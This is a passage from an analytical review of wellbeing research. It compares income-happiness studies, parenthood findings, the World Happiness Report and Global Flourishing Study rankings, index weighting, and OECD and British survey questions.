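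Ladder scores rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so a doubling of income went with roughly the same gain for rich and poor. People with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 scored 0.23 points higher than those on $60,000 to $90,000, and people above $120,000 scored another 0.23 points higher. Feelings also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that a high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness.

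Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their smartphones at random moments and collected 1.7 million answers to "How do you feel right now?", on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average ratings rose with the logarithm of income as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

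Both studies measured how people feel from day to day, so a difference in definition cannot explain why one found a plateau and the other did not. Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions produced the plateau. A woman who was mildly cheerful yesterday and a woman who was delighted will both say yes, so the survey cannot detect any difference that money makes between them. In the studies that found a plateau, over 70 per cent of answers from even the poorest group were already at the top of the scale for good feelings, compared with only 5.5 per cent in his own data.

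Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they compared people who held the same happiness rank within their income band. For those about 15 per cent from the bottom, feelings improved with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. For people in the middle, feelings kept improving at much the same rate, and for the happiest they improved faster above $100,000 than below it. The plateau was therefore real, but only for unhappy people, perhaps because money cannot do much about bereavement or clinical depression. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their questions could detect unhappiness but not distinguish degrees of happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare such questions to a memory test that most elderly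 people pass easily, which can identify dementia but reveals little about differences among everyone else.

The definition of wellbeing does explain part of the original contrast. Kahneman and Deaton measured life evaluation on an eleven-point ladder and feelings with yes-or-no answers, so their two measures differed in scoring as well as in subject. Killingsworth used similar continuous scales for both, and income was still more closely linked to life satisfaction (a correlation of 0.17) than to feelings (0.09). A hedonist should therefore give a high income less weight than a life satisfaction theorist would, though neither has good reason to think income stops mattering at $75,000. The link with feelings is also weak in absolute terms, since the typical person on $250,000 felt only about five points better, out of 100, than the typical person on $15,000.

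None of these studies shows that money causes the difference, since cheerful people may earn more. Killingsworth's participants were not a representative sample, although their incomes closely matched the census. In 2024 he reported that millionaires are considerably more satisfied with their lives than people with high incomes. But that comparison used life satisfaction, so it does not show whether millionaires feel better from day to day.

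In the Gallup data, the relative importance of other circumstances also depends on the measure. The table gives the effect of each circumstance as a multiple of the effect of a roughly fourfold higher income. Negative numbers mean that people in that circumstance did worse.

| Circumstance | Good feelings | Stress | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 0.03 | −1.93 | 0.48 |
| Children at home | 0.08 | −2.47 | −0.11 |
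| Caring for an elderly or disabled relative or friend | −0.49 | −2.99 | −0.25 |
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −9.82 | −0.78 |
| No time with friends or family yesterday | −7.13 | −3.73 | −0.75 |

Graduates rated their lives higher than other people did, but they had hardly any more good feelings and were more stressed. A day without company mattered about seven times as much as income for good feelings, but less than income for life ratings. Part of that gap arises because the questions about company and headaches covered the same day as the questions about feelings.

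### Children

The review *Parenthood and Happiness* concluded that, contrary to what most people believe, most of the evidence suggested children make life less happy, particularly for women, single people and poorer people with children still at home.

In Kahneman and colleagues' day reconstruction study, looking after children ranked below shopping and cooking for good feelings, and barely above housework. White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, adapted the method to also cover people's thoughts about each activity, such as whether it was worthwhile or meaningful. Time with children ranked around the middle of 18 activities for pleasure, far below watching television. For reward, work ranked first and time with children was not far behind. Commuting ranked low on both. As The Psychologist reported, White and Dolan concluded that time with children is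 relatively "bad time" if only pleasure counts, but relatively "good time" if reward counts too.

Even the result for pleasure depends on what counts as time with children. *How Parents Fare* (Musick, Meier and Flood, 2014) included any activity with a child present, such as a family meal, not just childcare. It used a national survey in which people rated three randomly chosen activities from the previous day, from 0 to 6, for happiness, sadness, stress, tiredness and meaning. Parents were happier and found their activities more meaningful when their children were present. Mothers were less happy, more stressed and more tired with their children than fathers were, but did not find the time more meaningful. This may be partly because fathers spent most of their time with children in leisure. A partner was also present in 61 per cent of fathers' activities with children and 31 per cent of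 mothers'.

Life satisfaction differs less between parents and other adults. Deaton and Arthur Stone used a Gallup survey of 1.8 million people to study Americans aged 34 to 46. According to Princeton University's *Americans with and without children at home report similar life satisfaction* (2014), people with children at home rated their lives higher, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for education, income, health and religion. However, parents reported more of nearly every emotion, including enjoyment, worry, stress and anger. Subtracting bad feelings from good ones would hide this, because a parent with intense ups and downs could get the same total as someone whose days are all much alike.

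Parents most often score higher than non-parents on measures of meaning. Hudde and Jacob (2025), in *Parenthood in Europe*, compared more than 43,000 people in 30 countries. Those with children at home were more likely to feel that what they did in life was valuable and worthwhile, whatever their sex, social position or country. Their life satisfaction varied much more. Women of low social status were less satisfied if they had children, while parents in the Nordic countries were more satisfied and found more meaning in life. If the Nordic difference comes from family policy, as Hudde suggests, low satisfaction may result from how a country treats parents rather than from having children.

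Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues (2026), in *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?*, found a similar pattern among 5,556 volunteers in ten countries. Parents looked better off on most measures until the researchers accounted for whether people had a partner. After that, there was no clear difference in happiness or life satisfaction, but parents still reported more meaning. The size of that advantage is hard to judge because the combined estimate was large, at 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference was clear only in Greece when each country was analysed separately.

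### Who becomes a parent

All these comparisons are limited because parents and childless people differed before any children arrived. In *Happy People Have Children*, Cetre, Clark and Senik (2016) used a German survey that had followed the same people for decades. Those who went on to have children were already happier, years beforehand, than those who never did, and their better living conditions did not fully explain the difference. If a survey finds that parents are happier, the reason may therefore be only that happier people are more likely to have children.

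Musick and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same parent's activities with and without children present, but this comparison doesn't show whether having children makes parents happier overall. A father may be happier at the playground than at his desk and still be less happy overall than he would have been without children, if having them has left him with less sleep and money and made the rest of his day worse.

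Following people through a first birth comes closer to telling prospective parents what they want to know. In Hudde and Jacob's early results, described in the University of Cologne's *More Meaning, Less Happiness?*, life satisfaction rises around the birth and soon falls again, while the sense of meaning stays higher. However, couples may already be happier while planning a child, so the "before" score may be unusually high. The results also apply only to people who had children, so they cannot show what would happen to someone who does not want any.

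Deaton thinks it was a mistake to expect a difference between parents and people without children. Some people like oranges and others like apples, he says, and nobody expects the orange eaters to have better lives. Cetre and colleagues make the same argument about choice in general. A desire theorist would agree, because both groups get what they want if those who want children have them and the rest don't. The argument is weaker in countries where people have little access to birth control or face strong pressure to have children, and parents there do tend to be less satisfied than other people.

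### What goes with a meaningful life

In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (2013), the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked nearly 400 American adults how happy and how meaningful their lives were. The two answers were strongly correlated, but happiness was linked to good health, having enough money and thinking about the present, while meaning was linked to giving to others, thinking about the past and future, and having more worry and stress.

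Baumeister and colleagues let people decide for themselves what "meaningful" meant. If most people think a meaningful life involves sacrifice, those who make sacrifices may call their lives meaningful for that reason alone.

The analysis also looked at each answer while holding the other constant, which carries the same risk as in the gene expression studies. Suppose happiness and meaning correlate at 0.7, and worry correlates at −0.2 with happiness and not at all with meaning. Holding happiness constant, the correlation between worry and meaning becomes

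(0 − 0.7 × −0.2) ÷ √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.2²)) ≈ 0.20

Worriers would seem to have more meaningful lives when compared with equally happy people, although worry and meaning were unrelated. But worriers who are as happy as everyone else probably have some other advantage.

Abdallah and Mahoney avoid this problem by not holding either answer constant. They used the 2012 European Social Survey, which covered 29 countries, to see how people's circumstances predicted life satisfaction and, separately, a dozen or so answers about meaning, autonomy, competence and similar things. The samples ranged from about 33,000 to 40,000 people. These are some of the differences:

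| Circumstance | Life satisfaction | Eudaimonic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | No clear link | More meaning, autonomy, competence and energy |
| Being retired | No clear link | Less meaning and competence, but more interest in what one is doing |
| Being a woman | Higher | More meaning, but less autonomy, self-esteem and energy |
| Doing housework | Higher | Less meaning, competence and energy |
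| Being self-employed | Lower | More meaning and competence |
| Working in education or care | Lower | More meaning |

A statistical office that asked only about life satisfaction would have no reason to worry about people who do housework, while one that asked about competence might. The result for meaning may not hold everywhere, though. A British study that Abdallah and Mahoney cite found that people who mainly looked after the home had a greater sense of purpose than people in jobs. It also found that migrants were more satisfied with their lives than other people but had less sense of purpose.

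The table shows only the most interesting contrasts. For a typical eudaimonic question, only about a quarter of the 63 estimates differed from those for life satisfaction by being statistically significant only for the eudaimonic question, noticeably larger or opposite in sign. "No clear link" is also weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because a link can be significant for meaning and just miss significance for life satisfaction even when the two are almost the same size. The reversals are more convincing. Circumstances also explained less of the variation in eudaimonic answers (roughly 5 to 18 per cent) than in life satisfaction (23 to 27 per cent), so a government that wanted to increase people's sense of meaning would learn less from these results about how to do it.

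### High on one measure and low on another

Imagine a single mother who works in a care home. She is often tired and stressed, rates her life 5 out of 10, and strongly agrees that what she does is worthwhile. Her brother is a well-paid accountant without children. He feels fine most days and rates his life 9, but doubts that much of what he does is worthwhile.

A hedonist would say the brother is better off, unless the mother's sense of doing something worthwhile is itself a pleasant feeling that the questions about mood did not measure. White and Dolan's ratings of reward do not show whether it is, because someone can judge an hour worthwhile without enjoying it.

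Life satisfaction theorists would also say the brother is better off, but because he rated his life a 9 and the mother rated hers a 5. She knew how meaningful her life was when she gave that rating, so a researcher who adds points for meaning is overruling her.

A desire theorist would first need to know what each of them wants. If the mother wanted children and useful work more than anything, she may be doing better than her score suggests. If her brother never wanted either, he loses nothing by not having them.

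An objective list theorist would treat the mother's answer about meaning only as evidence. On this view, how well her life is going depends on whether she is actually close to her children and achieving something at work, and if pleasure is also on the list, her exhausting days lower her wellbeing. Ryff or Deci and Ryan would consider her other answers as well as the one about purpose, since a care worker may have very little say over how she spends her day.

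A pluralist would say that the right measure depends on who is asking. A friend who wonders whether the mother regrets having children would learn more from asking what the children mean to her than from her rating of 5 out of 10.

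## One question or an index: why country rankings disagree

A country can rank high on one measure of wellbeing and much lower on another. In 2026 Sweden came fifth in the World Happiness Report, which ranks most of the world's countries by how people rate their lives. But in the first results of the Global Flourishing Study, which averages answers about health, meaning, relationships and other things, it came thirteenth out of 22 countries, below Nigeria, Egypt and Tanzania.

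### How the two rankings work

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by one question from the Gallup World Poll, the Cantril ladder, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The editors average each country's answers over three years. Finland came first in 2026 for the ninth year in a row, with a score of 7.764, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026 complex global picture of social media and happiness* (2026). Gallup lists the rest of the top ten as Iceland, Denmark, Costa Rica, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands, Israel, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026 full country rankings* (2026) shows that Britain and the United States only just made the top 30.

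The report also contains figures on income, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity, corruption and whether people have someone to count on. These figures do not affect the ranking, but the editors use them afterwards to explain why some countries score higher than others. Emotions do not affect the ranking either, although the report defines wellbeing as a combination of life evaluations, positive emotions and negative emotions (Scientific American, 2026). A country whose people rated their lives highly but were often sad would not rank lower because of their sadness.

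Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Byron Johnson of Baylor University lead the Global Flourishing Study. The paper *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results, which cover 202,898 people, most of whom answered in 2023. The researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years. Their index has two questions in each of six domains, all answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

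| Domain | What the two questions cover |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Life satisfaction; how happy people usually feel |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether what they do is worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose in life |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can give up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Whether they are content with their relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would want |
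| Financial security | How often they worry about living expenses; how often they worry about safety, food or housing |

A country's score is the average of all twelve questions. VanderWeele and colleagues also publish an average without the two money questions, so readers can estimate each country's score on those two, where a high score means little worry.

| Country | Ten questions without money | Two money questions | All twelve |
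|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 | 6.3 | 8.10 |
| Israel | 8.00 | 7.2 | 7.87 |
| Philippines | 8.11 | 5.7 | 7.71 |
| Mexico | 8.19 | 4.9 | 7.64 |
| Poland | 7.63 | 7.2 | 7.55 |
| United States | 7.18 | 6.8 | 7.11 |
| Sweden | 7.04 | 7.4 | 7.10 |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 | 6.3 | 6.79 |
| Turkey | 6.59 | 5.0 | 6.32 |
| Japan | 5.93 | 5.7 | 5.89 |

The latest results look much the same. *The things that money can't buy* (Laine Perfas, December 2026) lists the top five as Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland, with Japan and Turkey at the bottom. Many participants had left the study by then. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62 per cent answered the second annual survey, but only 38 per cent in Indonesia and 39 per cent in Mexico, compared with 84 per cent in the United States. If contented people were more likely to stay, dropout would raise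 the scores of the countries that lost the most participants, unless the researchers' statistical adjustments fully corrected for it. But the same five countries led in the first survey, before anyone could drop out.

The two rankings also cover different countries. Finland, Denmark and Costa Rica are not in the Global Flourishing Study, so nobody knows whether Indonesia would have ranked above them. Israel is the only country in both the top ten of the World Happiness Report and the top five of the Global Flourishing Study.

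### The case for many dimensions

In 2025 VanderWeele and Johnson argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that one question cannot adequately measure wellbeing, and that researchers should measure several dimensions. They also objected that income influences ladder scores too much, and that this is the main reason the Nordic countries come top.

Their own study provides some of the best evidence for measuring dimensions separately. Self-rated physical health gets worse with age, while the sense of meaning tends to increase. People who suffered abuse as children volunteer more as adults, on average, but report showing less love and care for others. A single question would miss these differences. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* used data on 1.2 million people in 162 countries from 2009 to 2019 and likewise found that ladder scores and a broader measure of flourishing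 followed different trends.

Most surprisingly, richer countries tend to score higher on the ladder but lower on meaning, and often lower on relationships and character. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener had reported a similar result for meaning in 2014. Within countries, however, financially secure people tend to find more meaning in life.

The two results are compatible. Suppose that in a rich country, poorer people rate the meaning in their lives at 6 and richer people at 7, while in a poor country the figures are 8 and 9. Richer people report more meaning in both countries, but the rich country has the lower average.

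VanderWeele and colleagues suspect that the decline of religion in rich countries explains much of the pattern. They do not claim that economic growth destroys meaning. People who attend religious services more than once a week average 7.67 on their index, compared with 6.86 for those who never attend. This is a correlation, and it concerns the whole index, not just meaning.

People in some countries may also be more inclined to choose high numbers on any question. This habit alone cannot explain the pattern, because it would raise ladder scores in poorer countries too. It could explain part of the pattern if it is stronger for some questions than for others, as it seems to be among Egyptians.

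How much the finding matters depends on what wellbeing is. If meaning is part of it, as many objective list theorists and eudaimonic psychologists think, a country that gets richer and loses its sense of purpose has lost part of its wellbeing even if its ladder scores rise. If wellbeing is life satisfaction, people's ratings already reflect any such loss.

If Japan and Sweden do badly in different ways, averaging twelve answers hides the difference, just as a single question does. So VanderWeele and Johnson's argument for an index is mainly a reason to publish each dimension. *Well-being is more than happiness and life satisfaction*, a study of 21 European countries, recommends using a composite score and the separate dimensions together, which avoids the problem as long as readers look at both.

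### The editors' reply

The editors of the World Happiness Report responded in February 2026. *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*, by Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, argues that most components of such an index, like health, finances and relationships, are causes of wellbeing and not wellbeing itself. It also argues that an index reflects what its designers think is important, whereas people who answer the ladder question decide that for themselves.

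The objection about causes assumes that the editors are right to describe wellbeing as "the quality of life as we experience it". A hedonist or a life satisfaction theorist could agree that friendship is only a cause of wellbeing, but an objective list theorist thinks it is part of wellbeing and belongs in the index. The editors' point is stronger about money, which almost everyone regards as a means. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether financial security is part of wellbeing, so they publish the average with and without it.

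The two money questions are worded to ask how often people worry, and worry is unpleasant. A hedonist who would never include income in an index might therefore include these questions and leave out the ones on character.

An index that combines life satisfaction with its causes also risks the double counting that arose with the training scheme for unemployed people. If illness makes a woman dissatisfied with her life, it lowers both her health score and her satisfaction score.

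### Weights that change the order

The objection about weights is easiest to assess with an example. Here are two invented countries, scored on the study's six domains.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Health | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Meaning | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Character | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Relationships | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Financial security | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| **Average, all six equal** | **7.17** | **7.25** |
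| **Average without financial security** | **7.00** | **7.70** |
| **Average with financial security counted twice** | **7.29** | **6.93** |

Southland wins if the six domains count equally. To find out when the order changes, let *w* be the share of the total that goes to financial security, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. The countries tie when

7.0(1 − *w*) + 8.0*w* = 7.7(1 − *w*) + 5.0*w*

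which gives a *w* of about 0.19. In the equal index, *w* is one sixth, or about 0.17. Northland would therefore take the lead if financial security counted for a fifth instead of a sixth, and it is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to show which is right.

Giving every question equal weight is still a choice of weights, so the designers might change the ranking without considering them. If they added a third money question to the twelve and averaged all thirteen, financial security would count for 23 per cent of the total and Northland would rank first.

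Mexico, for example, ranks above Israel when the index leaves out the money questions, but below it when they are included. Based on the published averages, Israel moves ahead of Mexico once those questions count for more than about 8 per cent of the total.

In this survey, Indonesians evaluated their own lives more favourably than Swedes did. Indonesia had the highest average of all 22 countries on eight of the twelve questions, including life satisfaction. The editors, who use the two countries as an example, say that Indonesia's place well above Sweden reflects the weights in the index, "not how Indonesians and Swedes evaluate their own lives". The figures do not support this. If the other ten questions keep equal weights, Sweden overtakes Indonesia only when the two money questions count for more than about 55 per cent of the total.

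Weights therefore matter a great deal when countries have similar totals but different strengths, and hardly at all when one country is ahead on nearly everything. An index could show readers which case applies by giving the range of ranks each country could get under different reasonable weights.

Pluralists would answer that using the ladder alone also sets weights. The editors' best argument for using it alone is that a government needs a single measure to compare policies, as Layard, one of the editors, argued in 2019. The editors would also rather estimate from data how much each influence matters than rely on researchers' opinions. They add that life satisfaction predicts election results better than economic measures do, and that it predicts migration. This is good evidence that the answers reflect something people care about, but it does not show that nothing else makes their lives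 go well.

### Whether one question is better than none

The argument about single questions began before this exchange, when VanderWeele was defending them. Ryff and colleagues had objected to recommendations that large surveys include a few simple wellbeing questions, and to descriptions of wellbeing research as a recent field. They pointed out that social scientists had been studying wellbeing since the middle of the twentieth century, and that researchers who ignore earlier work cannot build on it.

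VanderWeele (2020) replied that a scientist sceptical about the subject may have room for only one wellbeing question, but if she includes it, she may discover something that persuades her to include more next time. Some single questions also correlate strongly with much longer questionnaires, which suggests that people think about several parts of their lives when they answer.

*Response to Response* (2021) rejects the idea that, for questions about wellbeing, "one is better than none". It argues that single questions perpetuate a simplistic view of wellbeing, and that researchers should choose measures for their particular scientific question instead of recommending the same ones to everybody.

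VanderWeele seems right about the individual scientist. Researchers whose heart study has room for only one wellbeing question will learn more by asking it than by leaving it out. Ryff's worry makes more sense for the field as a whole. Researchers have to repeat the same question to compare their results with older ones, so a question chosen for its brevity can remain the standard for decades. For example, according to Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, the World Happiness Report uses the ladder mainly because it is the Gallup World Poll's main wellbeing question.

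### The ladder and thoughts of money

A correlation is not enough to support VanderWeele and Johnson's complaint about income. Replication Index's *How to Measure Happinesses* (2025), a blog post by Ulrich Schimmack, criticises researchers who assume that a measure is biased because it correlates strongly with national income. Money buys food, shelter and medicine, so people in rich countries may rate their lives more highly because their lives really are better.

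The editors add that Nordic countries have advantages besides income. People there are more likely to believe that a stranger would return a lost wallet, and when researchers dropped wallets as an experiment, people in those countries did return more of them. But the ladder could still make people think about money more than they otherwise would.

*The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) found that the ladder brings money and status to mind more than things such as relationships. This is plausible, since people talk about climbing the social ladder and being on the bottom rung. In 2010 John Helliwell, now an editor of the World Happiness Report, and three colleagues had speculated that the image might encourage people to think more materialistically and compare themselves with others. However, the report's editors cite the 2010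 work for its finding that income had a similar effect on ladder scores and on life satisfaction.

Padgett and colleagues, who include VanderWeele and Johnson, compared the two questions in the Global Flourishing Study. Their paper comes closest to a reply to the editors. They grant that policymakers may prefer a single question, but argue that it should be life satisfaction. The table shows each question's correlation with the rest of the index, averaged over the 22 countries.

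| Domain | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Health | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Meaning | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Character | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Relationships | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Life satisfaction had a higher average correlation than the ladder in every country. The researchers had expected the ladder to be more closely linked than life satisfaction to the money questions, but in 14 of the 22 countries it was not. Still, money is the only domain in which the ladder's correlation comes close to that of life satisfaction. The ladder is nearly as strongly linked to financial security as to relationships, whereas life satisfaction is much more strongly linked to relationships. This gives some support to the idea that money plays a larger part in people's answers to the ladder question.

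The comparison is less decisive than it looks because it assumes that a good question is one that agrees with VanderWeele's index, a standard the editors could say they never accepted. The order of the questions may also have helped life satisfaction in the comparison. The ladder came at the start of the survey, while life satisfaction came straight after the happiness question, so people may have given similar answers to those two because they were close together. And if some people answer 10 to most questions but not to the ladder, life satisfaction will correlate better with the other questions even if it measures wellbeing no better.

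### The same question in different surveys

Padgett and colleagues think switching to life satisfaction would considerably change the World Happiness Report's ranking, but Gallup's own data suggest the change might be modest. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (Barrington-Leigh, 2025) compares rankings based on both questions in the Gallup World Poll, the Global Flourishing Study and the World Values Survey, another large international survey. The last column of the table gives the share of countries that moved by more than a quarter of the ranking.

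| What he compared | Correlation between rankings | Large moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder and satisfaction, same people, Gallup | 0.92 | 6% |
| Ladder and satisfaction, same people, Global Flourishing Study | 0.59 | 27% |
| Ladder in Gallup and in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.80 | 14% |
| Satisfaction in the World Values Survey and in Gallup | 0.69 | 28% |
| Satisfaction in the World Values Survey and in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.56 | 24% |
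| Satisfaction in the World Values Survey, ladder in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.75 | 19% |

Country rankings based on the ladder and life satisfaction questions agree closely in Gallup's survey but poorly in the Global Flourishing Study. If they disagreed simply because the questions measure different things, they should disagree by about as much in every survey. Life satisfaction rankings also differ a lot from one survey to another, though they should agree if people understood the question in the same way everywhere. The World Values Survey's life satisfaction rankings even agree better with the Global Flourishing Study's ladder rankings than with that study's life satisfaction rankings.

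Changes over time do not explain this, because Gallup's ladder averages for the countries in the Global Flourishing Study have been stable for years and have consistently differed from that study's averages. The influence of one answer on the next does not explain it either. The Global Flourishing Study asked the ladder and life satisfaction questions close together, and interviewers even reminded people of the ladder before asking about life satisfaction, yet the answers disagreed more than in Gallup's poll, where the questions were far apart.

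In some countries, individuals' answers on life satisfaction and the ladder seem inconsistent. Egypt's average for life satisfaction in the Global Flourishing Study was 2.7 points higher than its ladder average, so it ranked near the top on satisfaction but near the bottom on the ladder. Whichever step of the ladder Egyptians chose, their most common satisfaction score was 10. In Tanzania, the most common satisfaction score among people who put themselves on the bottom step was 0, but nearly half as many gave a 10. It is hard to believe that so many people thought their lives were the worst possible and were completely satisfied with them. Barrington-Leigh suggests that some may have answered almost at random, or used only 0, 5 and 10.

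In the same data, the two questions differ less on what goes with a good life than on how countries rank. Barrington-Leigh used fifteen characteristics, such as income, marriage, unemployment and exercise, to predict each person's answers to both questions in all 22 countries. Of the 330 pairs of estimates, only one clearly disagreed, the effect of gender in Tanzania. Even in Egypt, the two questions gave fairly similar results. If everyone in a country adds two points to their answer, the country's place in the ranking changes but the difference between its employed and unemployed people does not. A government can therefore rely on these surveys more safely when deciding whether to spend money on reducing unemployment than when comparing its people's happiness with that of people in Sweden.

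### Definition or method

Comparing different measures within the same survey helps show whether a disagreement is about definitions, and comparing the same question across surveys helps show whether it is about method. By this test, both contribute to the disagreement over Indonesia and Sweden, but method probably accounts for a large part of it. Indonesia's average for life satisfaction in the World Values Survey is 2.3 points higher than its ladder average in Gallup's poll. Gallup's own averages for the two questions are usually much closer, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Indonesians also answered the ladder question quite differently in Gallup's poll and in the Global Flourishing Study.

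The surveys differ in many ways that could affect their results, including translation, the time of year, the questions asked first, and whether people answer by telephone or online. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating their averages as "rankings" for reasons like these. The warning applies equally to the World Happiness Report, which compares answers in dozens of languages.

The finding about meaning and national income is more likely to reflect a real difference in what the questions measure, because the same people answered the meaning and ladder questions in the same survey. But Egyptians also answered the ladder and life satisfaction questions in the same survey, and the gap between those answers is too strange to attribute to two different ideas of wellbeing. Using the same survey removes only the differences between surveys. People may still use the numbers differently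 from one question to the next, and more so in some countries than in others.

Researchers could learn more by giving random halves of each country's sample different wordings, with everything else the same, and then repeating the experiment in a second survey. Barrington-Leigh also suggests interviewing people in the countries with unusual answers. An interviewer could ask an Egyptian who puts himself halfway up the ladder and says he is completely satisfied what he meant.

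## What governments chose to count

Governments also run their own surveys, and most rich countries now follow the OECD's advice on how to ask about wellbeing. Statistical offices usually add the questions to a survey that already covers work, income or health. Each extra question costs money and tires respondents, so an office that accepts a broad definition of wellbeing may still have room for only one or two questions.

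### Five questions in 2013

In its first guidelines, the OECD (2013) divided subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia, a broader definition than Diener's. It recommended five core questions, all answered from 0 to 10. One was about life satisfaction, three were about how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before, and one was about how worthwhile they found the things they did in life.

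The OECD advised statistical offices with room for only one question to ask about life satisfaction. It preferred this to the Cantril ladder, which it considered about as good technically, because the satisfaction question is simpler and interviewers have to explain the ladder. It included three questions on affect because no single question can cover all feelings. Britain's Office for National Statistics had tried out a question on whether people feel the things they do are worthwhile. The OECD called this question "experimental" because no theory yet connected it to eudaimonia as a whole.

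These reasons concern what works in a survey, not whether satisfaction matters more than feelings or purpose. But offices mostly collected what the OECD had put first. By 2023, about 90 per cent of OECD countries collected life satisfaction in a comparable form. All but four countries had asked some version of the worthwhile question at least once, but Abdallah and Mahoney report that only six asked it regularly. The OECD later counted seven. Most countries also collected data on feelings, but in such different ways that the results were hard to compare.

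One difficulty with the worthwhile question was translating it. In some languages it seemed to be about a person's achievements, and in others about whether their life was worth living.

### Twelve elements of eudaimonia

The OECD commissioned a paper from Abdallah and Mahoney to help it decide what to ask about eudaimonia. Abdallah and Mahoney assessed fourteen candidates on criteria such as how many theories include them, whether they predict later health and other benefits, and whether statistical offices already measure them. They rejected "flow", or complete absorption in a task, because it did poorly on nearly every criterion, and helping people because it is not a feeling. They put four of the remaining twelve in a core set, added five more for a standard set, and classed three as experimental.

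| Element | 2024 proposal | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and purpose | Core | Core questions |
| Autonomy | Core | Eudaimonia questions |
| Competence and accomplishment | Core | Eudaimonia questions |
| Relatedness | Core | Left for separate guidelines |
| Personal growth | Standard | Eudaimonia questions |
| Self-esteem | Standard | Eudaimonia questions |
| Hope | Standard | Life evaluation questions |
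| Vitality | Standard | Mental health questions |
| Interest | Standard | Mental health questions |
| Doing good to others | Experimental | Experimental questions |
| Balance and harmony | Experimental | Experimental questions |
| Pursuit of challenge | Experimental | Not included |

Relatedness did well on the criteria, but the OECD (2025) left it for future guidelines on social connections, partly because the OECD was unsure whether good relationships are part of subjective wellbeing or a cause of it. The same doubt applies to autonomy and competence, which the OECD kept. In *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, Martela and Ryan (2023) had urged governments to measure whether people's basic psychological needs are met. An office that uses only the OECD's eudaimonia questions will cover autonomy and competence but not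 whether people feel close to anyone.

The same survey question can be used to measure different components of wellbeing. Abdallah and Mahoney proposed a British question about how hopeful people feel about their future as a measure of eudaimonia, but the OECD adopted it as a measure of life evaluation.

### Satisfaction, worth and pain

The new core has three questions and takes about a minute. The first is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" (OECD, 2025). The second is the worthwhile question, and the third is "Over the past 7 days, how would you rate your pain on average?"

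The OECD kept the question about whether people feel the things they do in life are worthwhile because nearly every theory of eudaimonia includes meaning, and because people's answers differ from their answers about life satisfaction. Higher ratings on the question are also associated with better health and longer life. Changing its wording would have interrupted the records of the countries that asked it most often.

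It dropped the questions about feeling happy, worried and depressed yesterday from the core, though it still recommends questions about yesterday's feelings for large surveys. Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so an office needs at least 2,000 respondents, and ideally 5,000, to get a fair picture. Many offices had also been using screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety, which are designed to detect lasting problems rather than passing feelings.

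The OECD therefore looked for one feeling that it could measure well on its own. It chose pain because doctors have long used the pain question, pain is linked to problems such as suicide and lower productivity, and the usual mental health questionnaires do not cover it. The OECD stresses that pain is only one example of affect.

This core measures only half of what a hedonist wants, because it records pain but not pleasure. A woman who had a delightful week and a woman who was bored throughout may both answer 0 to the pain question. The OECD intends the question to cover mental as well as physical pain, but a grieving widower with no aches may not realise this. The OECD advises statistical offices to test how people understand the question.

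The OECD chose questions for their statistical quality, brevity, usefulness for policy and consistency with existing data. None of these criteria concerns whether something is good for people in itself. A sense of purpose could meet all four just by predicting good health, even if it had no value of its own. The official definition also leaves unclear whether eudaimonia is part of subjective wellbeing. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* points out that the definition in the OECD guidelines mentions evaluations and feelings, while the summary of the guidelines adds eudaimonia.

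### Britain's four questions

Britain's Office for National Statistics asks four questions about personal wellbeing, each answered from 0 to 10:

- "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?"
- Overall, how far do you feel that what you do in life is worthwhile?
- "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?"
- "Overall, how anxious did you feel yesterday?"

People with different theories of wellbeing can learn different things from the answers.

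| Theory | Most relevant answers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Happy, anxious | Other feelings, such as boredom and physical pain |
| Life satisfaction theory | Satisfied | Whether people know the relevant facts about their lives |
| Desire theory | Satisfied, as indirect evidence | What people want and whether they have it |
| Eudaimonic psychology | Worthwhile | Autonomy, competence, growth and relationships |
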